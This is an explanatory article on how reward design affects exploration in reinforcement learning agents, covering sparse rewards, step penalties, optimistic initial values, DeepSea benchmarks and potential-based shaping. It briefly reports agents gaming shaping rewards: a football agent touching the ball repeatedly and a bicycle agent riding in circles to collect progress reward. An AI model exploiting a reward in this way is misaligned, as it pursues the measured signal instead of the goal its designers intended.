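# How reward design shapes exploration in reinforcement learning agents trained from scratch

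## How an agent trained from scratch learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The agent has to try actions to find out what reward they bring, whereas supervised learning provides the right answer for each example.

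An agent trained from scratch starts with random parameters and no demonstrations, human data or earlier training. It learns about its task only from the rewards it happens to encounter, so whoever designs the reward also determines, often unintentionally, whether the agent learns anything.

### A small game and its vocabulary

In one example, an agent crosses water on a path of stepping stones. On each turn it can move up, down, left or right, or pick up whatever lies on its stone. Exactly one of these five actions is correct each time, and any other sinks the stone and ends the attempt. The agent gets some wood after two correct actions, a key after three more, and a gem after another five, so reaching the gem takes ten correct actions in a row. Getting the gem also ends the attempt.

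One attempt is an episode. The state is everything that matters for what happens next, in this game the agent's stone and the items it carries. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. The reward function assigns a number to each step, for instance 1 for picking up the gem and 0 for everything else. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

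G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a gem worth 1 on the tenth step adds only 0.39 to the return as seen from the first stone. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, and it favours policies that reach their goal sooner. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

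### Two update rules

Q-learning keeps an estimate of every action value, in a table for a small game and in a neural network for a large one. After each step from state s to state s′ with reward r, it corrects one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which combines the reward just received with the value of the best next action. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state, and is zero if the episode has ended. The learning rate η controls how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. The agent then usually takes the action with the highest value.

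Murphy applies the rule to a line of three squares with a reward of 1 at one end, using γ = 0.9, η = 1 and initial estimates of zero. In the first episode, the estimate for the final move rises to 1. In the second, the estimate for the move before it rises to 0.9, and in the third, the estimate for the move before that rises to 0.81, so value spreads backwards from the reward by one step per episode.

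Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters θ directly. The basic version, REINFORCE, plays out a whole episode and then applies

θ ← θ + η Σ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and Gₜ is the return from that step onwards. The gradient term ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the action more likely. A high return pushes hard in that direction, a negative return pushes the other way, and a return of zero does not push at all.

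### When every episode returns zero

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for the gem and nothing for wood or key, and every Q-value starts at zero. The agent makes one correct move, then a wrong one, and the episode ends. For each step, the bracket in the Q-learning rule equals 0 + γ·0 − 0 = 0, so no estimate changes. Until an episode in which the agent picks up the gem, all five actions stay tied in every state and the agent keeps choosing among them at random.

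REINFORCE multiplies every term in its gradient estimate by the return, so it stalls when every episode in a batch returns zero, because the estimate is then exactly zero (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, *Zero Collapse*, 2026). Many methods subtract a baseline from the return to reduce noise, but subtracting the batch average doesn't help here, since the difference is zero whenever all the sampled returns are equal (*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

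The argument is exact only for the basic rules with these starting values. High initial Q-values would break the tie, because an action's value would fall below those of untried actions once it was tried without reward. A small penalty per step has a similar effect. Neural networks also start with small accidental differences between actions, and a learned baseline introduces errors. Kumar and colleagues note that such errors can move the policy even when all returns are zero, though not systematically towards reward. This drift may do harm. *Action Guidance* (2020), a paper on training agents for a real-time strategy game, suggests that many zero-reward updates may have made the policy settle early on a narrow set of actions. Its method skips the update whenever a batch contains no reward.

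*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tests the argument directly on a language model, which is not trained from scratch but to which the same arithmetic applies. The model had to find a path through a graph with ten branches. Under each of four training methods, it never received a reward and ended with zero success, even though two of the methods used roughly five times as much training as the others. On a smaller graph, where the model sometimes succeeded by luck at the start, every method solved the task.

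### Random actions and entropy

Until the first reward arrives, the agent's progress depends on how it varies its actions. Q-learning usually uses ε-greedy choice, which picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest value. Boltzmann choice makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/τ), so a higher temperature τ gives more randomness. In Murphy's example of two actions worth 4.9 and 5.1, Boltzmann choice at τ = 1 picks the weaker one 45 percent of the time, while ε-greedy choice at ε = 0.1 picks it only 5 percent of the time. Before the first reward, this difference disappears. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) uses this fact to analyze a long chain of states, where both schemes choose uniformly at random until the agent first reaches the rewarding state.

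ε-greedy choice has a further weakness once the agent has learned a habit. Every path remains possible, but *Agent Spaces* (2021) notes that a path's probability falls exponentially with each departure from the habit. With five actions and ε = 0.1, a particular departure has a 2 percent chance, and a particular sequence of three has a chance of 8 in a million. In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) attribute poor exploration to a lack of persistence. Their agent repeats each random action for a random number of steps, which improved exploration on a large set of tasks.

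In policy-gradient methods the randomness sits in the policy itself, and training tends to wear it away. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how an unregularised policy can lose its uncertainty too soon and settle on a poor solution. The standard countermeasure is entropy regularisation. The entropy of a policy in a state is

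H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

The policy's entropy, H, is zero when the policy always chooses the same action. With five actions, H is greatest, about 1.61, when all five are equally likely. Training adds H, times a small coefficient, to the quantity it maximises.

The benefit of an entropy bonus is less clear than its popularity suggests. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) found that in some environments higher entropy smooths the optimisation problem and permits larger learning rates, a benefit separate from exploration. The bonus's coefficient is also hard to set because, according to *Remember to be Curious* (2026), exploration collapses if it is too small and training becomes unstable if it is too large. The agents in that paper therefore also take occasional uniformly random actions.

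More important for an agent without rewards, an entropy term has no idea where the gem is. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the point for continuous actions drawn from a bell curve with separate parameters for centre and width: the entropy gradient changes the width and leaves the centre alone, so direction has to come from reward. On the stepping stones a uniform policy already has the maximum entropy. The most the term can do is keep it uniform. (An exploration bonus, an extra reward for novelty that the agent computes for itself, does favour some states over others.)

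### The wait for a first success

If episodes are independent and each random episode succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p episodes on average, and the probability that n episodes all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. On the stepping stones, each random choice has a one in five chance of being correct. The wood requires two correct choices, so p is 1/25. The key requires five, so p is 1/3,125. The gem requires ten, so p is (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in 9.8 million.

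After a million episodes, the chance that the agent has never held the gem is still about 90 percent. After 9.8 million it is 37 percent, and a 95 percent chance of at least one success takes about 29 million. Each further choice in the chain multiplies these episode counts by five. Unlike this game, most real games rarely end the episode after a wrong step and offer many routes to the same item, but they also require far more than ten steps.

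*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates the effect of a small, distant target from the effect of delayed reward, using a model simple enough to solve analytically. An agent chooses a series of velocities and receives most of its reward for ending close to a target. When the target is small and the initial policy lands far away, learning time grows exponentially with the square of the initial distance and with the number of spatial dimensions. The number of time steps has little effect on learning time. Delayed reward only adds a comparatively short phase in which the agent, already reaching the target, learns a straighter route.

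That result depends on giving the initial policies the same spread of endpoints however many steps they take, so that a longer episode does not make a hit less likely. On the stepping stones, a longer episode does make a hit less likely, because each extra stone divides p by five. In both cases, what matters is the probability that the untrained policy hits the reward. Vastola and Rajan call the corresponding quantity in their model the hitting probability.

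### Kinds of reward

A sparse reward is zero in almost all the states an untrained agent visits. Rewarding the agent only for the gem is an extreme case. A dense reward varies at most steps, giving frequent feedback. On the stepping stones, the designer could give a small reward for each correct choice. However, a reward's density is a poor predictor of how difficult the task is. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) reports a task on which a denser reward lowered the success rate. It also reports that the distance between completing a subtask and collecting its reward strongly affected the quality of the learned policy.

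A featurised reward is one that the designer computes from a few named features of a state or event. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

R(s, a, s′) = w₁φ₁(s, a, s′) + w₂φ₂(s, a, s′) + …

For the stepping stones, let φ₁ equal 1 on the step where the agent acquires the wood and 0 on every other step, and define φ₂ and φ₃ in the same way for the key and the gem. Weights of (0, 0, 1) reward only the gem, and weights of (1, 1, 1) reward all three items. Because the features are nonzero only at a pick-up, an untrained agent receives no reward in 24 out of 25 episodes even with weights of (1, 1, 1). This reward is featurised, because the designer calculates it from weighted features, and sparse, because an untrained agent rarely receives it. A reward for each correct choice is also featurised, but it is dense. Successor features make use of the separation between weights and features when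 the values of items change.

An agent receives a milestone reward the first time in an episode that it obtains a listed item or achievement. With all three items on the list, the agent finds the wood after 25 episodes on average. Once it collects the wood every time, the key is three correct choices away and takes another 125 episodes, and the gem then takes another 3,125. The waits total 3,275 episodes, compared with 9.8 million when only the gem is rewarded, though the agent also needs time to master each stage.

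A shaping reward is an extra reward that the designer adds to the task reward to guide learning. The risk is that the agent may pursue the extra reward for its own sake. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball learns to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

### Discovery, consolidation and transfer

The waiting-time formula covers only discovery, when the agent first receives a reward. After that, the agent can still fail at consolidation, which is learning to obtain the reward reliably.

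When the agent that earns 1 only for the gem uses tabular Q-learning, its first success raises the value of only the last of the ten choices. The ninth gains value when the agent next makes nine correct choices by luck, which takes about two million episodes, and the eighth can gain value only after the ninth has. With η = 1, passing value back to the first choice takes about 2.4 million episodes on top of the 9.8 million needed to find the gem. Storing past steps and reusing them for learning updates can greatly reduce this delay. REINFORCE credits all ten choices at once, but only slightly. If the policy is a table of scores that starts uniform, with η = 0.1 and no discounting, one success raises the probability of each correct choice from 20 percent to about 21.6 percent, and finding the gem again still takes about 4.4 million episodes.

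Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, measured finding the reward and learning from it separately in DeepSea, a test environment whose reward lies at the end of a chain of correct choices. One of the learners was A2C, a policy-gradient method with a learned value estimate. Each run lasted 12,000 episodes. At depth 12, A2C found the reward in all 15 runs, and its final success rate was 0.889. At depth 14, it still found the reward in 12 of 15 runs, but its final success rate was zero.

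An agent can also lose a reward it was already collecting. Kumar and colleagues trained bidding agents in repeated auctions, where an agent that loses every auction earns zero. The agents started with bids high enough to win. At one learning rate, all three runs of a method with a learned value estimate improved substantially, then fell to almost no reward and stayed there. An update had pushed the bids below the winning price, and the agents then won too rarely to learn to raise their bids again.

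Transfer is the use of a trained policy, or parts of it, on a new task or in a new environment. Rewarding the agent for reaching the key instead of the gem would set a new task on the same stones, while rearranging the stones would create a new environment. Even a perfect record on the original stones is little evidence that a policy will work on rearranged ones, because a policy can achieve that record by memorising ten moves. Murphy describes the usual safeguard, which is to generate a new level for every episode so that the agent has to handle a family of levels and cannot fit itself to one.

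## A corridor with one payment at the end

A corridor has N squares and a goal beyond the last one. On every square, the agent can either move forward one square or go back to the first. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing on the way. Unlike on the stepping stones, a wrong choice does not end the episode, but the agent must advance N times in a row to reach the goal.

An agent that picks between the two actions at random needs 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 2 steps on average. Let E(N) be the average for N advances in a row. The agent needs E(N−1) steps to complete the first N−1, then takes one more step, and half the time that step sends it back to begin again:

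E(N) = E(N−1) + 1 + ½E(N)

This simplifies to E(N) = 2E(N−1) + 2, with E(1) = 2. The average is 2,046 steps for N = 10 and about 2.1 million for N = 20.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning* uses such an environment to prove that ε-greedy exploration cannot always find a good policy quickly. It also describes an algorithm, Explicit-Explore-or-Exploit, that always takes a polynomial number of steps (growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), so the corridor is hard only for agents that explore it inefficiently.

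### Random search before the first success

Whitehead (1991), in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how long a Q-learning agent moves at random before it first reaches the goal when only the goal gives a reward and all its value estimates start at zero.

Whitehead's theorem applies to environments in which any action can be undone in one step and the mix of helpful and harmful actions is the same at every distance from the goal. Let P₊ be the share of distance-changing actions that lead away from the goal. If P₊ is above one half, the expected search time grows exponentially with the greatest possible distance from the goal. At P₊ = 0.55, adding ten steps to that distance multiplies the time by about seven. If P₊ is one half, the time grows linearly.

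The corridor falls outside this class because no single action undoes a return to the start, but the agent's first search there is just as random. Whitehead expected harmful actions to outnumber helpful ones in many interesting problems, and gave the example of a robot building an engine by fitting parts together at random. He proposed outside help, either from a critic that rewards good actions immediately or from other agents that the learner can watch.

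### Charging for every step

In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) showed that Q-learning can make the search tractable without such help, given one small change: either a penalty for every action or higher initial values.

The original scheme, called the goal-reward representation, gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The action-penalty representation gives −1 at every step until the agent reaches the goal. If the agent needs T steps, its return is γᵀ⁻¹ under the goal reward and −(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) under the penalty. Both fall as T grows, and with the same discount factor below 1 they rank all policies identically. However, until an untrained agent first reaches the goal, it gets feedback only from the penalty.

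A corridor with four states (three squares and a goal) is short enough to work through by hand. Suppose all values start at zero, η = 1, γ = 1, and the agent always takes the action with the highest value. For the worst case, suppose it also breaks every tie by returning to the start.

Under the goal reward, this agent never leaves the first square. Returning earns 0 and leads to a square worth 0, so the values stay tied and the agent returns again. If it broke ties at random instead, it would need 14 steps on average, with no upper limit.

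Under the step penalty, the same agent reaches the goal in ten steps:

| Step | Square | Action | New value of that action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | return | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | advance | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | return | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | return | −2 |
| 5 | 1 | advance | −1 |
| 6 | 2 | advance | −1 |
| 7 | 3 | return | −2 |
| 8 | 1 | advance | −2 |
| 9 | 2 | advance | −1 |
| 10 | 3 | advance | −1 (goal) |

After the first step, the agent values returning at −1 and advancing, which it hasn't tried, at 0, so it advances. At step 3 it returns from the second square. The reward of −1, added to the −1 value of the best action in the square it reaches, gives returning a value of −2. Actions that turn out worse than estimated lose value in this way until an untried action has a higher value. The second episode takes four steps and the third takes six, and from then on the agent walks straight to the goal.

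The advantage grows quickly as the corridor gets longer. With ten squares, and ties broken in the same unlucky way, the penalised agent needs 90 steps, while random search needs 2,046 on average.

A step penalty can also help after the first success. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compares action gaps, the differences in value between the best action and the next best. A learner with imprecise estimates is less likely to confuse the two actions when the gap is wide. At a discount factor of 0.95, the gap was about 0.0024 under a goal reward and 0.0485 under a step penalty. A goal reward of 20 instead of 1 would widen the gap just as much, but it would not help exploration.

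### The bounds and their conditions

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Exploration with and without a Map*, state the guarantee for an environment with n states. With a penalty of 1 per action and values starting at zero, Q-learning reaches a goal within a number of steps proportional to n³ at worst, however it breaks ties. They assume that:

- each action always has the same effect in a given state;
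- the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the agent always knows which state it is in;
- the environment does not change.

The cubic growth comes from environments with many actions. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* gives the bound as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The corridor has only two actions, so its worst case grows with n².

For any method that starts without knowledge of the environment, the worst-case number of steps to the reward grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of states. Koenig and Simmons prove this with a chain in which each state has one action leading to the next state and a separate action leading to each earlier one. An unlucky agent tries all the backward actions first, and after most of them it has to walk forward again through familiar states. Any such method can need at least (n³ − n)/6 steps to reach the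 end of a chain of n states, or 1,330 steps for 20 states.

Q-learning can still take far more steps than necessary in a particular environment, because it stores the values of actions but not where they lead. Koenig and Simmons compare it with a variant that builds a map and takes the shortest known route to the next untried action. In one family of environments with 101 states, Q-learning can need 62,475 steps, while the variant needs at most 3,974.

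### Optimistic initial values

The step penalty works because an initial estimate of zero is too high. The true values of advancing in the four-state corridor are −3, −2 and −1, so every untried action looks better than it is. Initial values above the true ones are called optimistic, and they produce the same search under a goal reward. Suppose all values start at 1 and γ = 0.9. Returning from the first square then yields 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is less than the 1 still attached to advancing. Without discounting (γ = 1), the new value would again be 1, and the agent would learn nothing from the attempt.

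*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) uses this effect to explain why an added reward sometimes speeds up learning. In its example, an ε-greedy agent whose values start at zero needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length under a goal reward, but only polynomially under a shaped version. Zero is pessimistic for the original reward but optimistic for the shaped one. With different initial values, learning from the shaped reward also takes exponential time, so the paper attributes the improvement to optimism rather than ε-greedy exploration. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) proves that one common form of shaping is equivalent to choosing initial values, and notes that a poor choice can slow learning.

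Pessimistic values can cause trouble even when every action earns a reward. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) considers a single choice between left, which pays 0.1, and right, which pays 1. Both values start at zero, and the agent always takes the higher one. Half the time it happens to try left first. The value of left then rises above zero and never drops below 0.1, so the agent never tries right. Adding a novelty bonus to the reward does not help, because the bonus raises the value of the action the agent has already tried. The optimism has to enter when the agent compares actions, so that it also counts in favour of the untried one. (Count-based bonuses, which are larger for rarely visited states, pursue a similar aim.)

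### Where a step penalty gives no direction

The penalty helps Q-learning because the table has a separate entry for each action, which the algorithm lowers when the action does worse than estimated. REINFORCE keeps no such table. If every episode in the corridor lasts exactly 20 steps and each step gives a reward of −1, every return is −20, whatever the agent does. Subtracting the average return leaves zero, so the policy does not change. Without the subtraction, each update makes the sampled actions less likely, but these changes average out to zero and favour neither direction.

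Ending the episode at the goal gives faster successes a higher return, but the agent can't learn from this until it has reached the goal. Before then, every episode runs to the time limit and earns the same return.

A different problem arises when a mistake ends the episode, as on the stepping stones. With a penalty of 1 per step and a gem worth 1, sinking immediately returns −1 and ten correct steps return −9, so the best policy is to sink. A penalty of 0.01 makes the gem worth reaching again, but Q-learning will probably still miss it. Once the agent has tried every action on the second stone without finding the gem, with γ = 1 it values moving there at −0.02 and sinking on the first stone at −0.01, so from then on it sinks at once. The guarantee does not apply to this game because it requires that the agent can get from any state to any other.

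Optimistic initial values work on the stepping stones. Suppose the gem gives a reward of 1, there is no step penalty, all values start at 1, γ = 0.9 and η = 1. The value of a fatal action falls to 0 after one attempt, while the value of the correct action on the same stone stays above 0, so the agent never repeats a fatal mistake. With ten stones and four fatal actions on each, it can fail at most 40 times, so it gets the gem by episode 41. Random search takes an average of 9.8 million episodes.

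All these results are weaker when chance affects the agent's moves. If the advancing action sent the agent back to the start half the time, even a perfect policy would need 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 2 steps on average. A bound based on the number of states is also of little use in a game with more screens than an agent could ever visit. Such games require a neural network in place of the table, and one update to a network changes the values of many states. An update may therefore lower the estimate for an action that the agent has never tried.

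### DeepSea and deep exploration

DeepSea turns the corridor into a standard test. It belongs to Behaviour Suite, a collection of small diagnostic environments that Ian Osband and colleagues published in 2020. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns, where N is the depth. At each step it drops one row and moves either left or right. A treasure worth 1 lies in the bottom right corner, and the agent reaches it only by moving right every time.

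Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, while moving left carries no penalty. The penalties for crossing the whole grid add up to only about 0.01, so a successful episode still returns about 0.99. But until the agent finds the treasure, these small penalties are the only reward signal it receives, so it learns to go left. A learner that responds to them will find the treasure less often than one that ignores them.

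Solving DeepSea efficiently requires deep exploration, which means taking an action now to learn something several steps later. Osband and colleagues had proposed a method for this in their 2014 paper on randomised value functions. Their agent keeps a range of value estimates that fit its experience so far. At the start of each episode, it draws one at random and follows it until the episode ends. The draws are nearly identical where the agent has plenty of data, but they differ widely where it has little, and some of those are very optimistic.

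Suppose the agent knows the effect of every action in the corridor except the last advance. If the drawn estimate gives that advance a positive value, the value spreads back along the corridor and makes advancing the best choice on every square, so the agent walks directly to the untried action. If positive and negative draws are equally likely, this happens in at least half of all episodes, however long the corridor is. An agent that chose at random on each of 20 squares would succeed about once in a million attempts.

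An agent can implement the method by adding random noise to its recorded rewards and then fitting its value estimates to the noisy rewards. For large problems, it can train several neural networks with different random components and follow one of them in each episode.

### Discovery and retention in DeepSea

In September 2026, Luo tested how deep several common learners could go in DeepSea. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network and a memory of past steps. PPO, like A2C, is a policy-gradient method, but it limits how far each update can change the policy. Disco103 is a learning rule discovered by automated search. None of them uses randomised value functions.

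Each method had 15 runs at each depth, with about 12,000 episodes per run. Luo counted a run as solved if its average return over the last fifth of training was at least 0.495, half the maximum. The table shows the number of solved runs out of 15:

| Method | Depth 8 | Depth 10 | Depth 12 | Depth 14 | Depth 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 15 | 15 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| DQN | 15 | 14 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
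| Disco103 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Disco103 with entropy bonus | 9 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| PPO | 11 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The entropy bonus did not extend the range of Disco103. At depth 8, the version with the bonus found the treasure in all 15 runs but solved the task in only nine. This version also used a different learning rate, so the bonus may not be the only cause.

A separate set of runs recorded when each learner first reached the treasure. Luo compared three of the methods with a policy that moved at random throughout and learned nothing, giving it the same number of episodes in each of 100 runs per depth. The table shows how many runs found the treasure at least once:

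| Method | Depth 12 | Depth 14 | Depth 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| DQN | 13 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Disco103 | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Random policy | 100 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 32 of 100 |

No learner found the treasure clearly more often than the random policy. A2C matched the random policy's success rate, and the other two did worse. The random policy's results fit a success probability of 1/2ᴺ⁻¹ per episode at depth N, or one in 8,192 at depth 14. This formula predicts that the random policy will find the treasure in 77 percent of runs at depth 14 and 31 percent at depth 16.

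The returns at the end of training suggest why the other two fell behind. A policy that moves right half the time loses about 0.005 per episode. A2C's typical return at depth 16 was −0.0049, so it was still moving almost at random. Disco103's was −0.00005, which corresponds to moving right about once in 200 moves. It had learned to avoid the penalty for moving right and had stopped searching. DQN's was −0.00025, which matches the penalty expected from the 5 percent of its moves that were still random. DQN reduces its randomness to that level over the first fifth of training, and even a fully random policy would find the treasure at depth 14 in only about a quarter of runs of that length.

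Agents often found the treasure without learning to reach it reliably. At depth 14, DQN's final success rate was 0.078 and Disco103's was zero. A2C's was also zero, despite its 12 discoveries. A random policy at that depth reaches the treasure only once or twice in 12,000 episodes, so a learner has very few successes to learn from. At depth 12, where random success is four times as frequent, DQN reached 0.737 and Disco103 0.517, both below A2C.

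Memory may explain some of the difference between the methods. At depth 14 in the first table, A2C recorded a positive return in seven of 15 runs but solved none. DQN did so in five runs and solved four. A2C learns from recent experience and then discards it, whereas DQN stores up to 100,000 past steps, about 7,000 episodes at this depth, and can learn from the same success many times. Luo did not vary the size of this memory in DeepSea, so the experiment does not separate its effect from other differences between the methods.

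## A simulated bicycle paid for progress

A designer can reward an agent for getting closer to a distant goal instead of waiting for the agent to stumble on it. Randløv and Alstrøm tried this with a simulated bicycle in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). In their first experiments, the agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, collecting the progress reward on every lap.

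### The task and the reward

The agent has to keep the bicycle upright and steer it to a goal. At each step it observes the angle of the handlebars, the lean of the bicycle, how both are changing, and the direction of the goal. It then chooses one of nine combinations of a turning force on the handlebars and a sideways shift of the rider's weight. *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm* (Martin, 2003) applies a different learning method to the same task, placing the goal 1 km away and counting any lean of more than 12 degrees as a fall.

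An agent can learn to balance the bicycle without a reward for progress. For balancing, Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* used a reward of −1 for a fall and 0 at every other step. An untrained agent soon falls, so it has a penalty to learn from in its first episode.

A reward for reaching the goal is much harder to earn. In Martin's simulation, a rider that leaves the handlebars alone and never shifts its weight falls after 1.74 seconds on average. At the 2.8 metres per second of Randløv's bicycle, that rider would fall about 5 metres into a 1,000-metre journey.

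Discounting makes the problem worse, even for a rider that never falls. The journey takes about 357 seconds, or 35,700 of the 0.01-second steps in Martin's simulator. With Randløv's discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at the goal adds only about 10⁻¹⁵⁶ to the return measured from the start.

Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away from it. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account that the agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. At 2.8 metres per second, each lap takes between 45 and 112 seconds. The bicycle approaches a distant goal for about half of each lap and earns the progress reward throughout that half.

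Laud (2004) writes in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that Randløv and Alstrøm tuned their shaping reward by hand until it was a workable compromise between balance and direction. Martin reports that their agent then needed 1,700 episodes to ride stably and 4,200 to reach the goal for the first time. The agent still tended to ride in circles that drifted towards the goal, covering about 7 km to reach a point 1 km away.

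### Why the loop is profitable

Suppose a route has three points, A, B and C, each closer to the goal than the one before. The agent can ride from A to B and from B to C. At C it can ride on to the goal or turn back to A. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, a progress reward of 1 for each move from A to B or from B to C, and no penalty for turning back.

With γ = 0.99, riding straight from A to the goal returns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² × 10, or about 11.8. One lap returns 1 + 0.99 + 0 = 1.99 and leaves the agent back at A, ready for another. Circling for ever therefore returns

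1.99 / (1 − 0.99³) ≈ 67.0

so the best policy never reaches the goal. To make finishing worthwhile, the designer would have to raise the goal reward above 66.3.

A step penalty does not necessarily stop an agent from gaining reward by repeating a loop. In Klassen's version of the problem, every step carries a penalty of 1, and a step in the right direction earns an extra 3. A step forward therefore yields 2 and a step back yields −1, for a total of 1. Without discounting, the agent can keep collecting this reward by repeating the pair indefinitely. A milestone reward would remove this incentive, because later repetitions would earn nothing for progress.

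### Charging for retreat

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that never changes which policies are optimal. The designer first assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

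The agent earns a reward for moving to a higher potential and pays for moving back down. To see why this leaves the optimal policy alone, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode of n steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Cancelling them leaves

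γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). The total is the same if the episode never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γⁿ shrinks towards zero. The agent's actions do not affect Φ(s₀), so shaping changes the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, and the policies' ranking does not change. This holds even when outcomes are random, because the terms cancel on every possible trajectory.

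For the three-point route, let Φ be 0 at A, 1 at B, 2 at C and 0 at the goal. The table gives the total reward for each move, including the 10 for reaching the goal:

| Move | Reward for approach only | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98 |
| C back to A | 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 2 = −2 |
| C to goal | 10 | 10 + 0.99 × 0 − 2 = 8 |

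A full lap now returns 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.98 − 0.99² × 2 = 0. Riding straight to the goal returns 9.8, the same as without shaping.

The potential must be zero at the end of every episode, which designers can easily overlook. If a fall at C ended the episode and the potential there stayed at 2, the agent would keep the shaping reward it got for reaching C. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the rule also applies to episodes cut short by a time limit.

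Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary, in the sense that any other shaping reward may lead to a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Other rewards are safe in some tasks. With γ = 0.9, for example, the approach-only reward does no harm on the three-point route, because turning back at C is worth about 6.3 and finishing is worth 10, but with γ = 0.99 the same reward makes the agent circle for ever.

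Parr (2024), in a lecture on *Shaping*, explains the condition using loops. Without discounting, potential-based rewards add up to zero around any loop. If the total for some other reward is positive, the agent will prefer to keep circling when the goal reward is small enough. If the total is negative, it can deter the agent from a task that requires going round, such as patrolling a building. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

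### Two grid worlds

Ng and colleagues tested their method on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. At each step, the agent chose one of four directions. It moved that way with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Each step gave a reward of −1, with no discounting.

They reasoned that an agent heading for the goal moves about 0.8 squares closer per step, so the expected number of steps left is roughly the distance divided by 0.8. They used the negative of this estimate as the potential. They also tried half that potential to see how an agent would do with a cruder estimate.

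In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If t is the estimated number of steps for the whole task and n is the number of flags collected so far, the potential was

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

The potential starts at −0.9t and rises by 0.2t with each flag. With no discounting, the shaping reward is 0.2t per flag plus 0.1t for the goal. Every successful episode collects 0.9t in total from shaping, so the milestones give the agent no incentive to delay finishing.

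Shaping sped up learning in these experiments. However, Laud notes that Ng and colleagues did little to analyse which potentials speed learning and which delay it. Their theorem covers only the optimal policy, which an agent can take a very long time to reach.

### The same optimum, a different search

Wiewiora's proof in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows how potential-based shaping affects an agent during learning. It compares two Q-learning agents with the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards and starts with the values Q₀(s, a), while the other receives no shaping rewards but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

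The first agent's update for a move from s to s′ with task reward r depends on

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a)

The second agent's update depends on

r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so moving it outside the maximum makes the two expressions identical. Both agents therefore change their estimates by the same amount, and their tables still differ by exactly Φ(s) after the first update. The same argument applies to every later update.

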